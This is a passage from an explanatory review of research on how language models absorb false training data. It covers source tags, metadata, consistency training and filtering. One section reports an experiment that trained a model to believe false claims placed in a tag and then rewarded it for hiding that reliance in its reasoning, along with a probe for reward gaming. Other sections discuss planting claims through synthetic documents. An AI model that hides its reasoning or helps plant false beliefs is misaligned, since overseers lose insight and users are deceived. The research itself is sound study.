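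The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, on subjects such as wars, royal disputes and AI-generated images. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims.

The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. State propaganda often repeats themes that journalists have already examined, while a viral image may be only hours old.

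Neither test shows what the models had learned from false training data, because a chatbot can search the web before it answers. It might debunk a story because it just found a fact-check, or repeat one because it just found the original hoax. Tech Policy Press points out that people who spread falsehoods try to fill "data voids", subjects with little other information available, and that such material can reach a model through its training data or a search. Developers also add instructions and filters, which can stop a false answer without changing what the model has learned.

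To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to turn off the search and compare two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the false claim. Zhang and colleagues could do this because they trained their own models. Journalists testing a commercial chatbot usually don't know whether a claim was in its training data.

Timing can sometimes rule out training data as the cause of a wrong answer. A model can't have learned a claim in training if the claim first appeared after its training data ended, as with a fake image from yesterday. Full Fact's second round of questions is harder to interpret. If a chatbot still repeats a claim after a fact-check has appeared, it may not have searched, may not have found the fact-check, or may have found it but relied on a worse source.

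## Can ordinary training teach a model which sources to trust?

The fine-tuning experiments described so far gave models little chance to learn that some sources are better than others, but pretraining offers more evidence. An encyclopaedia article about Marie Curie helps a model predict many other texts that mention her, while a made-up story on 4chan helps it predict very few. A model might therefore come to learn more from texts that look like encyclopaedia articles, even though nobody tells it which sources are reliable.

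Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) were the first to show clearly, in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, that ordinary training can teach a model which sources to trust. They later renamed the effect implicit meta-learning. Training changes how much the model later learns from different kinds of text.

### An experiment with meaningless tags

A model already has associations with a name like Wikipedia, so the researchers used random six-character strings as source cues. They also replaced the names of famous people with random five-character aliases.

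In the first stage, the model trains on definitions and question-answer pairs. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" is a tag and xyz stands for Cleopatra. Elsewhere in the training data, a question about what xyz did has the answer "queen". Definitions with this tag always fit the answers, while definitions with a second tag never do. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that abc is Socrates, although the answers describe someone who lived in the nineteenth century. Definitions and questions are separate texts, so a definition can help the model answer a question only if the model has stored it in its weights.

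In the second stage, the same model trains on definitions of new aliases, with no questions about them. Suppose one of these aliases is bgn, which stands for Charles Darwin. The definition is correct whichever tag it has, and nothing else in the training data mentions bgn. Afterwards, the researchers ask the model when bgn was born. If the tags made no difference to what the model learned, it would do equally well on aliases defined with either tag.

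The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an openly available base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and six questions about each of 4,000 people from a database of notable figures. The questions covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

| Group | People | Definition | Questions used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable tag | 1,000 | Correct, first stage | 5 each |
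| Unreliable tag | 1,000 | Wrong, first stage | 5 each |
| No definition | 400 | None | 5 each |
| New alias, reliable tag | 400 | Correct, second stage | None |
| New alias, unreliable tag | 400 | Correct, second stage | None |

The other 800 people were for comparison. The questions used real names for half of them, and the model never trained on the other half. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups.

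After the second stage, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases with the reliable tag than about the others. The advantage was small on the six ordinary questions but much larger on direct questions about the name behind an alias. In each stage, the training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition. The model had therefore learned to predict both sources' texts equally well, but it made more use of the reliable source's definitions when answering questions. This is a weak form of discounting that arose during training.

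In the first stage, however, the model did slightly worse on aliases that the unreliable source had defined wrongly than on aliases with no definition. It had partly absorbed the wrong definitions, although it was also training on five answers about each of those people.

The researchers also put each definition in the same text as the question, so the model could read it before answering. In that version, the model learned to ignore definitions with the unreliable tag, including those of new aliases. The tag was therefore a more effective warning when the model read a definition than when it trained on one.

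### What strengthens or weakens the effect

In the main experiment, the reliable tag always marked correct definitions and the unreliable tag always marked wrong ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then put the reliable tag on some wrong definitions and the unreliable tag on some correct ones. When the tags gave no information about which definitions were correct, the model treated the two tags the same. The more informative the tags were, the more the model relied on them.

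This reliance can mislead the model. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model accepted wrong definitions from the reliable source more than correct ones from the unreliable source, even though it had also trained on answers that showed which definitions were wrong.

Larger Pythia models showed a stronger effect. This may be partly because the test requires historical knowledge, since a model that hasn't learned when Socrates lived can't detect that a definition conflicts with an answer. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and in the larger models of the GPT-Neo family. On a harder set of questions about books, films and other creative works, Pythia 2.8B still showed the effect, but among the GPT-Neo models only the largest did.

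The effect does not require knowledge from pretraining, though. The researchers trained a much smaller model from scratch on aliases for numbers from 0 to 99 and on questions about whether an alias's number was in a list. The effect appeared in this model and in an image classifier. But when they gave the small model many more questions about each alias, it answered nearly all the test questions correctly and the definitions stopped making a difference, apparently because it could work out the numbers from the questions alone.

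Word order also matters. In the main experiment, each definition had the tag, then the alias, then the name. When the alias came after the name, the tags did not affect how well the model could give the name behind an alias. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B".

When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the effect was weaker on the ordinary questions and absent when the researchers asked for the name. A model predicts text from left to right, so a tag at the end can't influence its prediction of the name. For a model in training, an "April Fools" notice at the bottom of a newspaper page may be a weaker cue than one at the top.

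### How training on one text changes the answer to another

The second stage contains no questions, so answering questions about bgn correctly doesn't lower the loss. It is therefore puzzling that the model learns more from one tag than the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true.

The first concerns gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how quickly the loss on a text would rise if that weight increased. The training program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If the step size is η, a step on text A lowers the loss on text B by approximately

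η × (g_A · g_B),

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients. To calculate g_A · g_B, multiply the two numbers for each weight and add up the results.

Imagine a model with only two weights, trained with a step size of 0.1. Text A, the definition of bgn, has the gradient (2, 1). Text B is a question about bgn with its answer.

| Gradient of the question | g_A · g_B | Effect on the question of one step on the definition |
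| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 4 | Loss falls by about 0.4 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | Almost no change |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | Loss rises by about 0.3 |

The loss on the definition falls by about 0.5 in all three cases. The model learns the text of the definition equally well each time, but this helps it answer the question only in the first case. In that case, the two gradients are aligned, or point in similar directions.

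According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, the first stage changes the weights so that definitions with the reliable tag have gradients aligned with the gradients of questions about the same alias, and this alignment carries over to new aliases. A training step on "qwerty bgn Darwin" would then also improve the model's answers about bgn, without any training on questions about bgn.

Training in small steps can produce such alignment without anyone intending it. Suppose the program takes one step on text A and then one on text B. By the second step, the weights have moved, so the gradient of B has changed slightly. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total change in the weights is approximately

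−η(g_A + g_B) + (η²/2) ∇(g_A · g_B).

The first term is the change from a single step on both texts together. The second is a small extra change in the direction that increases g_A · g_B, so it tends to align the gradients. Krasheninnikov and colleagues base their hypothesis on earlier work by Nichol and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, who analysed this tendency in different ways.

If the hypothesis is right, the effect should weaken when each training step processes more texts, because there are fewer steps to align. The researchers tested this with a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, training each model until it stopped improving. Larger batches tended to weaken the effect, and it nearly disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. At a batch size of 32 texts, however, the trend may have begun to reverse.

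They also measured the gradients directly, after the first stage and before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with those of their questions, both by the measure in the table and by one that doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the difference existed before the model learned anything about the new aliases.

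A third measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no difference, or possibly one in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute this to the larger gradients of definitions with the reliable tag. But Smith and colleagues' analysis is about distances of this kind, so the measurements are better evidence for the alignment than for this explanation of it.

The second explanation is selective retrieval. On this view, the model learns equally from both sources and discounts one of them only when answering questions. During the first stage, it stores all the definitions, each in a slightly different form depending on its tag. It then learns to retrieve the reliable ones when it answers questions. It stores new definitions the same way, so it also retrieves those with the reliable tag more readily.

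To retrieve definitions selectively, a model must keep some trace of which tag each alias had. In a July 2024 summary, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov reports that a probe failed to find this trace for definitions in the usual word order, although the effect was present. He concludes that the model probably doesn't suppress unreliable definitions when it answers, and that the selective retrieval hypothesis is wrong or at least incomplete as stated. This is only moderate evidence, since probes can miss a signal.

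A simpler interpretation is that the model has learned what the tags mean. After the first stage, "qwerty" might mean "is" and the other tag "isn't", so the second stage would teach the model that bgn is Darwin and that qwe isn't Curie. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) makes the related proposal that the model infers a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains its training data, but doesn't test this on tagged definitions.

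Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that the model may learn such meanings but don't think this explains the result. The second-stage loss rewards the model only for predicting the words of each definition. Slocum and colleagues' models also understood the warnings but often still treated the claims as true.

### Do real source cues have the same effect?

Experiments with random tags show what training can do, but the evidence is mixed on whether models learn more from a newspaper than from a novel, which is what a developer would want to know.

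*Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included a description with no source, which matched one of the two. The paper then tested whether the model would give TechNews's description of the other 20.

The model followed TechNews 98 per cent of the time when TechNews had been right about all of the first 40, 100 per cent of the time when it had been right about 90 per cent of them, and 92 per cent of the time when it had been right about 75 per cent. When the two publications were equally reliable, the model followed TechNews 60 per cent of the time.

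These effects are large, but the task was easier than Krasheninnikov and colleagues'. The model had to choose between two descriptions of the same chatbot, and it could do this by learning that descriptions without a source tend to agree with TechNews. It also only had to recall the description. When the researchers tested whether a model would behave the way the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

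Style can also serve as a cue to a text's source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each one. One set appeared in five texts in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five texts in another style, such as a novel's. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the texts, then measured how often it gave a higher probability to the first style's version of a fact. A model with no preference would do so about 50 per cent of the time.

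| Comparison | Model prefers the first |
| --- | --- |
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| Scientific reports and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |

Newspapers kept their advantage over novels even when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching the style of the question. Two Chinese models also preferred newspapers to social media and good spelling to bad. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

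These figures may not measure trust. Models also learned more slowly from novels when the sources didn't conflict, perhaps because the facts were harder to pick out. One of the fictional biographies, for example, says that the city of Paris gave birth to its subject. The preference also varied with the kind of fact. Models favoured newspapers over novels in 80.1 per cent of comparisons about birth dates, but in only 55 per cent of those about employers.

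A second set of experiments is better evidence that models can learn which sources to trust. Li and colleagues attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added biographies with no source, most of which agreed with one group. The model then preferred that group's version of the facts even for people without added biographies. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, it had almost no preference.

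The model could learn which sources to trust even when they differed only in whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. The same method also changed its existing preferences. Its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the supporting biographies agreed equally often with each, and reversed when nine out of ten agreed with the novels.

Li and colleagues conclude that models prefer texts with features that have correlated with agreement in the rest of the data. They did not test whether the original preference for newspapers arose this way in pretraining.

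In 2025, Slocum and colleagues looked for implicit meta-learning with a larger model and far more text. As described earlier, they found that citing well-known institutions made no difference to belief. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, but the two tests differ in at least three ways. First, Li and colleagues trained models on competing claims in two styles, while Slocum and colleagues gave each model only one version of the documents. Second, Slocum and colleagues used far more text, and a preference that favours one style about 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is closely balanced could easily have no visible effect on a claim that 40,000 documents support. Third, an institution's name somewhere in a text may be a weaker cue than the style of the whole text or a tag at the start of every definition.

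Neither result shows that a model would learn to distrust an unreliable source in ordinary pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model went through its first-stage data 20 times, and every wrong definition came with five answers it could be checked against. For a model to have comparable evidence about the *Harrow Vale Gazette*, the newspaper would have to publish April Fools' editions on many subjects that other texts describe correctly. A model that learned that these editions are unreliable might learn less from the bicycle story, even though no other text mentions bicycles in Harrow Vale.

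In all these experiments, the model learns which sources agree with the rest of its training data. If most of that data is accurate, agreement is a good guide to reliability. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could provide the same kind of agreement. If a group of websites repeated one another's stories, the model might learn more readily from whatever they published next.

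## Which other kinds of training improve or weaken discernment?

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training taught a model to learn more from one source than another, but only because the data contained many answers that showed which source was unreliable. Developers can also intervene more directly by labeling the sources of training texts, training a model to be consistent or to reason before it answers, or removing suspect text. Researchers have mostly studied these methods for other purposes, so they have often measured how fast a model learns rather than whether it can tell true claims from false ones. One experiment instead trained a model to believe whatever it finds in a certain tag.

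### Labelling sources in pretraining

Developers usually train models on the text of web pages without the addresses. Putting the address at the top of each page gives the model another cue about the source. In the Harrow Vale example, the model could then connect the bicycle ban with the *Gazette*'s address instead of with the town.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether labels help a model store facts. They trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each biography contained about 48 bits of information, such as a birth date and an employer. After training on each person's details 100 times, the best models had stored at least one bit per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the details of roughly two million people.

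The researchers then added seven times as much text about other people, drawn from a pool so large that the same person rarely appeared twice. The model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but its capacity for them fell by a factor of up to 20, to about 100,000 people in this example. When each useful biography began with a special token, standing in for a web address like wikipedia.org, capacity fell by only a factor of two.

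Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect by themselves which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge. The junk biographies in their experiment weren't false, but learning them was useless because the people in them hardly ever came up again. When the junk was about the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm, even without labels. The experiment shows that a label helps a model concentrate on sources whose facts recur, whether or not those facts are true.

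In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. They put each page's domain name above its text for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. The table compares models with 1.6 billion parameters.

| Training | Tokens | Average on ten tests | TruthfulQA |
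| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| With domain names | 160 billion | 56.7% | 38.5% |
| Ordinary, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| On pages chosen by a quality filter | 160 billion | 56.0% | 37.8% |

The model trained with domain names matched the average score of one trained on 50 per cent more text. Its higher TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of better discernment, because more text and the quality filter raised the score almost as much. The remaining 0.7 points amount to about six of the 817 questions, and the researchers could run each method only once.

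Gao and colleagues also replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average was still 56.7 per cent. The strings showed which pages came from the same site but gave no information about the site's reputation. The researchers suggest that the model may learn which groups of pages are most useful, or may organise what it learns better, without any information about quality.

The real names did affect the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it answered 60.9 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with 4chan's. The model had learned to answer differently for different sources, which is part of discounting unreliable ones. But it scored 54.7 per cent without an address, so someone who just asked a question got little of the benefit. Addresses the researchers made up also improved the answers,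 which suggests that a deceiver could benefit from choosing a respectable-looking one.

If labels worked by showing the model what to trust, a direct rating of quality should work at least as well as a web address. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) labelled pages with a score for how educational they were. A score with three levels made no noticeable difference. With either a score at least ten times finer or web addresses, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion tokens of bare text. A simple label of "reliable" or "unreliable" would be even coarser than the three-level score, so it might not speed up learning. It could still improve discernment, but Fan and colleagues did not test that.

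A model that learns faster from all its sources will also learn their false claims faster. None of these experiments planted false claims in labelled pages and checked whether the model was less likely to treat them as true. An experiment with artificial languages suggests that labels can make a model worse at recognising a source when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, with up to five labels to identify the grammar. They left the labels out of half the training strings and all the test strings.

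Models trained without labels completed a string grammatically 81 per cent of the time when given its first five symbols, while models trained with all five labels never did. Both kinds succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when given 25 symbols. The models trained with labels apparently needed much more text to identify the grammar. This could matter because people's questions are often short and don't include a web address. But the grammars are very different from real language, and Gao and colleagues' models did improve on ordinary questions.

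Labels are more clearly useful when different answers are correct in different contexts. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping source information in news articles during pretraining helped modestly but consistently when the right answer depended on the place. It suggests that publication dates could also help with questions such as who is president. That would reduce the problem of outdated claims, but not necessarily that of hoaxes, which are false in every context.

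A label can also be useful even if the model never learns to disbelieve the text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scattered a warning tag through unsafe training text, then steered the model away from any continuation in which the tag was likely to appear. Developers could try the same with false text, but they would first have to identify which text is false.

### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training relies on conflicts between the model's own answers, so nobody has to identify false text. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models from scratch on an artificial language that only describes the order of 200 objects. The usual rules of ordering apply. For example, if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c, and c can't come before a.

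The models gave contradictory answers even though they had trained on consistent texts. A paradox from voting theory may explain this. Suppose ten local histories give the opening dates of a town's bridge, station and town hall.

| Number of histories | Order of opening |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | Bridge, station, town hall |
| 3 | Station, town hall, bridge |
| 3 | Town hall, bridge, station |

Seven histories put the bridge before the station, seven put the station before the town hall, and six put the town hall before the bridge. A model that follows the majority on each question will therefore give three answers that can't all be true, although no history contradicts itself.

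Betz and Richardson's remedy is self-training, in which the model writes texts that express its current beliefs and then trains on them. In a simplified version, the contradiction about the town would disappear like this:

1. The model starts with its most confident answers, and writes that the bridge opened before the station and the station before the town hall.
2. It continues the text. All the histories that contain both statements also put the bridge before the town hall, so the model writes that too.
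3. It trains on what it has written, which makes it less confident that the town hall opened before the bridge.
4. After enough repetitions, all three answers fit the order bridge, station, town hall.

The model's answers are now consistent, but they may be less accurate. If the station opened first and the bridge last, the model answered two of the three questions correctly before self-training and answers only one correctly afterwards. Self-training changed a correct answer to a wrong one because the correct answer conflicted with a false one that more histories supported. Six orders satisfy the rules, and the method does not favour the true one.

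Betz and Richardson found that self-training gradually made the models' beliefs more coherent. It also helped the models adjust related beliefs when they received new evidence. Both improvements concern how well beliefs fit together, not whether they are true.

In the real world, consistency should favour the truth more often than it does in this example, because other facts can expose a falsehood, as the added checks did in Krestnikov's experiments. But a carefully written falsehood can come with its own explanations. Slocum and colleagues' documents described bakers who use frozen butter as well as a hotter oven, so a model that has learned that cakes burn at 450°F could infer that frozen butter prevents the burning. The bicycle ban in Harrow Vale doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned, so consistency training would have no inconsistency to correct.

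Greater consistency could even make a false claim more harmful. One of Tian and Rizoiu's models gave false capitals when asked directly but still used the true ones in the guessing game. A more consistent model would use the same city in both cases, and if that city were the false one, the model would lose games that it used to win.

### Does reasoning training or a larger model help?

A model that reasons before it answers can notice some contradictions without any change to its weights. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that reasoning models were better at choosing between an encyclopaedia and fan fiction, but they compared finished products such as o3 and GPT-4o, which differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to give it to only one of two copies of the same base model, then compare how the copies judge documents in a prompt and how much each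 believes the same false documents after training on them.

The second comparison is necessary because a model that judges claims better when answering may still learn false ones during training. Reasoning at length about planted claims made little difference to whether Slocum and colleagues' models accepted them. A model reasons from what is already in its weights, and after such training the weights also contain invented evidence for the claim.

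Size has a similar limitation. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave models an outdated and a current piece of information and measured how often they answered correctly. One version left both items unmarked, another gave each a source and a date, and a third removed the outdated item.

| Parameters | Both items, unmarked | Both items, with source and date | Current item only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
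| 0.6 billion | about 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | about 44% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | about 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | about 41% | 95% | 100% |

With sources and dates, the two larger models did much better than the two smaller ones, but without them, the larger models did no better than the smallest. Greater size therefore seems to have helped the models use explicit cues, at least in this range, which is far below the size of leading models.

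The models in this test read text without being trained on it, and the evidence on training is less encouraging. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, larger models relied more on the reliable tag, but larger models also adopted Slocum and colleagues' planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones did. One explanation is that larger models learn more from any pattern in their data. This would help them discount false text when the data show which sources are unreliable, but would otherwise help them learn the false claims.

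The effect of further training also depends on which answers it rewards. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that rewarding a model for following any passage teaches something different from requiring it to reject misleading ones. It proposes testing each question with both a verified update and a plausible false one. A model that changes its answer in both cases has only become easier to persuade.

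### Training a model to believe what is in a tag

Sutradhar and Roger deliberately made a model easier to persuade. They wanted it to treat any claim inside a "facts" tag in its prompt as something it already knew. Each main training example was a false claim inside the tag, followed by a document that presupposed the claim. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to predict the documents, then put new false claims in the tag and asked it questions about them.

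On simple questions, the belief rate for these unseen claims rose from 0.09 in the ordinary model to 0.65 after training on 100 other claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model had evidently learned a general rule about the tag. After the first 100 claims, each tenfold increase added only about 0.1. The number of different claims seems to have mattered more than the number of documents about each one. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the belief rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

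The rule also applied to false claims from two public datasets, where the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000. After a user told the model twice that it was wrong, it still maintained the false claim in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for the ordinary model. Models trained directly on a claim resisted correction more strongly.

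Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, agreed with the claims at a rate of about 0.9, but the rate was at most 0.2 when Sutradhar and Roger excluded answers that named the prompt as the source. In most cases, then, the model followed the tag's instruction but still attributed the claim to the prompt. The figure of 0.86 may therefore not apply to more capable models.

To make the model believe claims only when they were in the tag (which corresponds to the narrow change in the Harrow Vale example), the researchers had to keep the changes to the weights small at each training step. They also had to add ordinary conversations with an empty tag or no tag, which showed the model where the claims did not apply. With larger weight changes, or when trained only on documents, the model came to believe false claims even without the tag.

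Training on false claims also made models worse at telling real things from made-up ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with real things and made-up names such as "orrenite", comparing the average probability of being real that models gave each group. The difference was 0.94 for the original model, 0.84 after training with the tag, and 0.62 on average for models trained on a single false claim without the tag. The models trained on one claim gave made-up names a 34 per cent probability of being real, up from less than 1 per cent before. Training on one falsehood without the tag can therefore weaken a model's judgement on unrelated subjects.

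#### Training against the measure of success

After this training, the model still sometimes wrote that it was relying on "the provided facts". Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded the model when it acted on the false claim and never mentioned the tag, even in its written reasoning.

This raised the belief rate further, but the reward was defined in almost the same way as the belief rate. The researchers warn that the model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag while believing the claims no more than before. In one of their failed attempts, the model almost stopped writing any reasoning and its belief rate reached a perfect 1.0, which shows how misleading the score can become.

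They therefore also examined the model's activations, which had played no part in the reward, using a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the activations in a middle layer are pushing the model towards, even if the model never writes them. For layer l, the lens calculates

word scores = U · norm(J_l h_l)

Here h_l is the list of activations at that layer, and J_l is a table of numbers that approximates how a small change in them would change the final layer's activations. The model's last two steps then apply: norm rescales the result, and U turns it into a score for every token. The researchers count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens are on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken".

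Just after the ordinary model read a false claim in the tag, the average count was 0.53, or about one such word in every two lists of ten. For true claims, it was 0.01. After training with the tag, the count was 0.01 for both, so the internal sign of falsehood had disappeared. This suggests that the model was doing more than acting as if the claims were true.

Fine-tuning might have changed the activations so much that a lens made for the ordinary model no longer worked. To check this, Sutradhar and Roger made a new lens for each trained model, and the results were the same. The lens also appears to measure something related to belief, because after reinforcement learning the model was less likely to keep defending claims with higher counts. The researchers found no such relationship before reinforcement learning. A count near zero still doesn't prove that the model believes a claim, since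 the model could represent doubt in a way that doesn't match any word on the list.

Training the models to trust the tag apparently also made them less sensitive to untagged falsehoods. When the system prompt contained a set of simple false statements without the tag, the lens count was 1.74 in the ordinary model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones.

### Removing false text before training

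A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by removing false text before training. Some of the best measurements of filtering come from attempts to remove a subject rather than falsehoods. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that know little about medicine. Removing individual medical tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents, while doing less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, token filtering made learning about medicine take 7,000 times as much computing power. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, and it worked despite errors in the labels if pretraining was long enough.

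This shows that a filter can keep a subject out of a model, but false statements are harder to filter out. A classifier can recognise medical text from its vocabulary, while a false sentence about a drug may differ from a true one by a single number. Filters for general quality are closer to what a developer would need. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, such a filter raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.6 points and the average across ten tests by 0.3, though their data had already been through the same filter once.

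Filters also remove good text. *FLUX* (2026) reports that rejecting whole documents reduced a collection of web text by 44.8 per cent, to 23.4 billion tokens. Much of this loss was unnecessary, because many rejected pages had only a few bad lines. Removing just those lines preserved more text and produced better models. A filter for falsehoods could similarly remove fact-checks, which have to repeat a false claim to correct it.

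Some false text will always get through a filter. If a campaign publishes 500,000 documents and the filter catches 99 per cent of them, 5,000 remain. That could be enough to plant a claim using Slocum and colleagues' method, although pretraining would dilute the documents much more than their method does.

Filtering may also leave a model poorly prepared for text that the filter missed or that the model reads later. *DETER* (2026) found that a model whose developers had filtered out medical text needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. This is the length of about 200 of Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents. *DETER* also combined filtering with training that made the model worse at predicting medical text, and relearning then took about 2.1 million tokens. But a developer would want a model to know a false claim and reject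 it, and neither method teaches that.

The people who build a filter also decide what counts as good text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a study of filtering methods, describes a classifier from 2020 that removed pages if they were too unlike a sample from Wikipedia, books and other selected web pages. Such a filter might reject a patient's accurate forum post about a drug's side effects but accept a hoax written in the style of an encyclopaedia.
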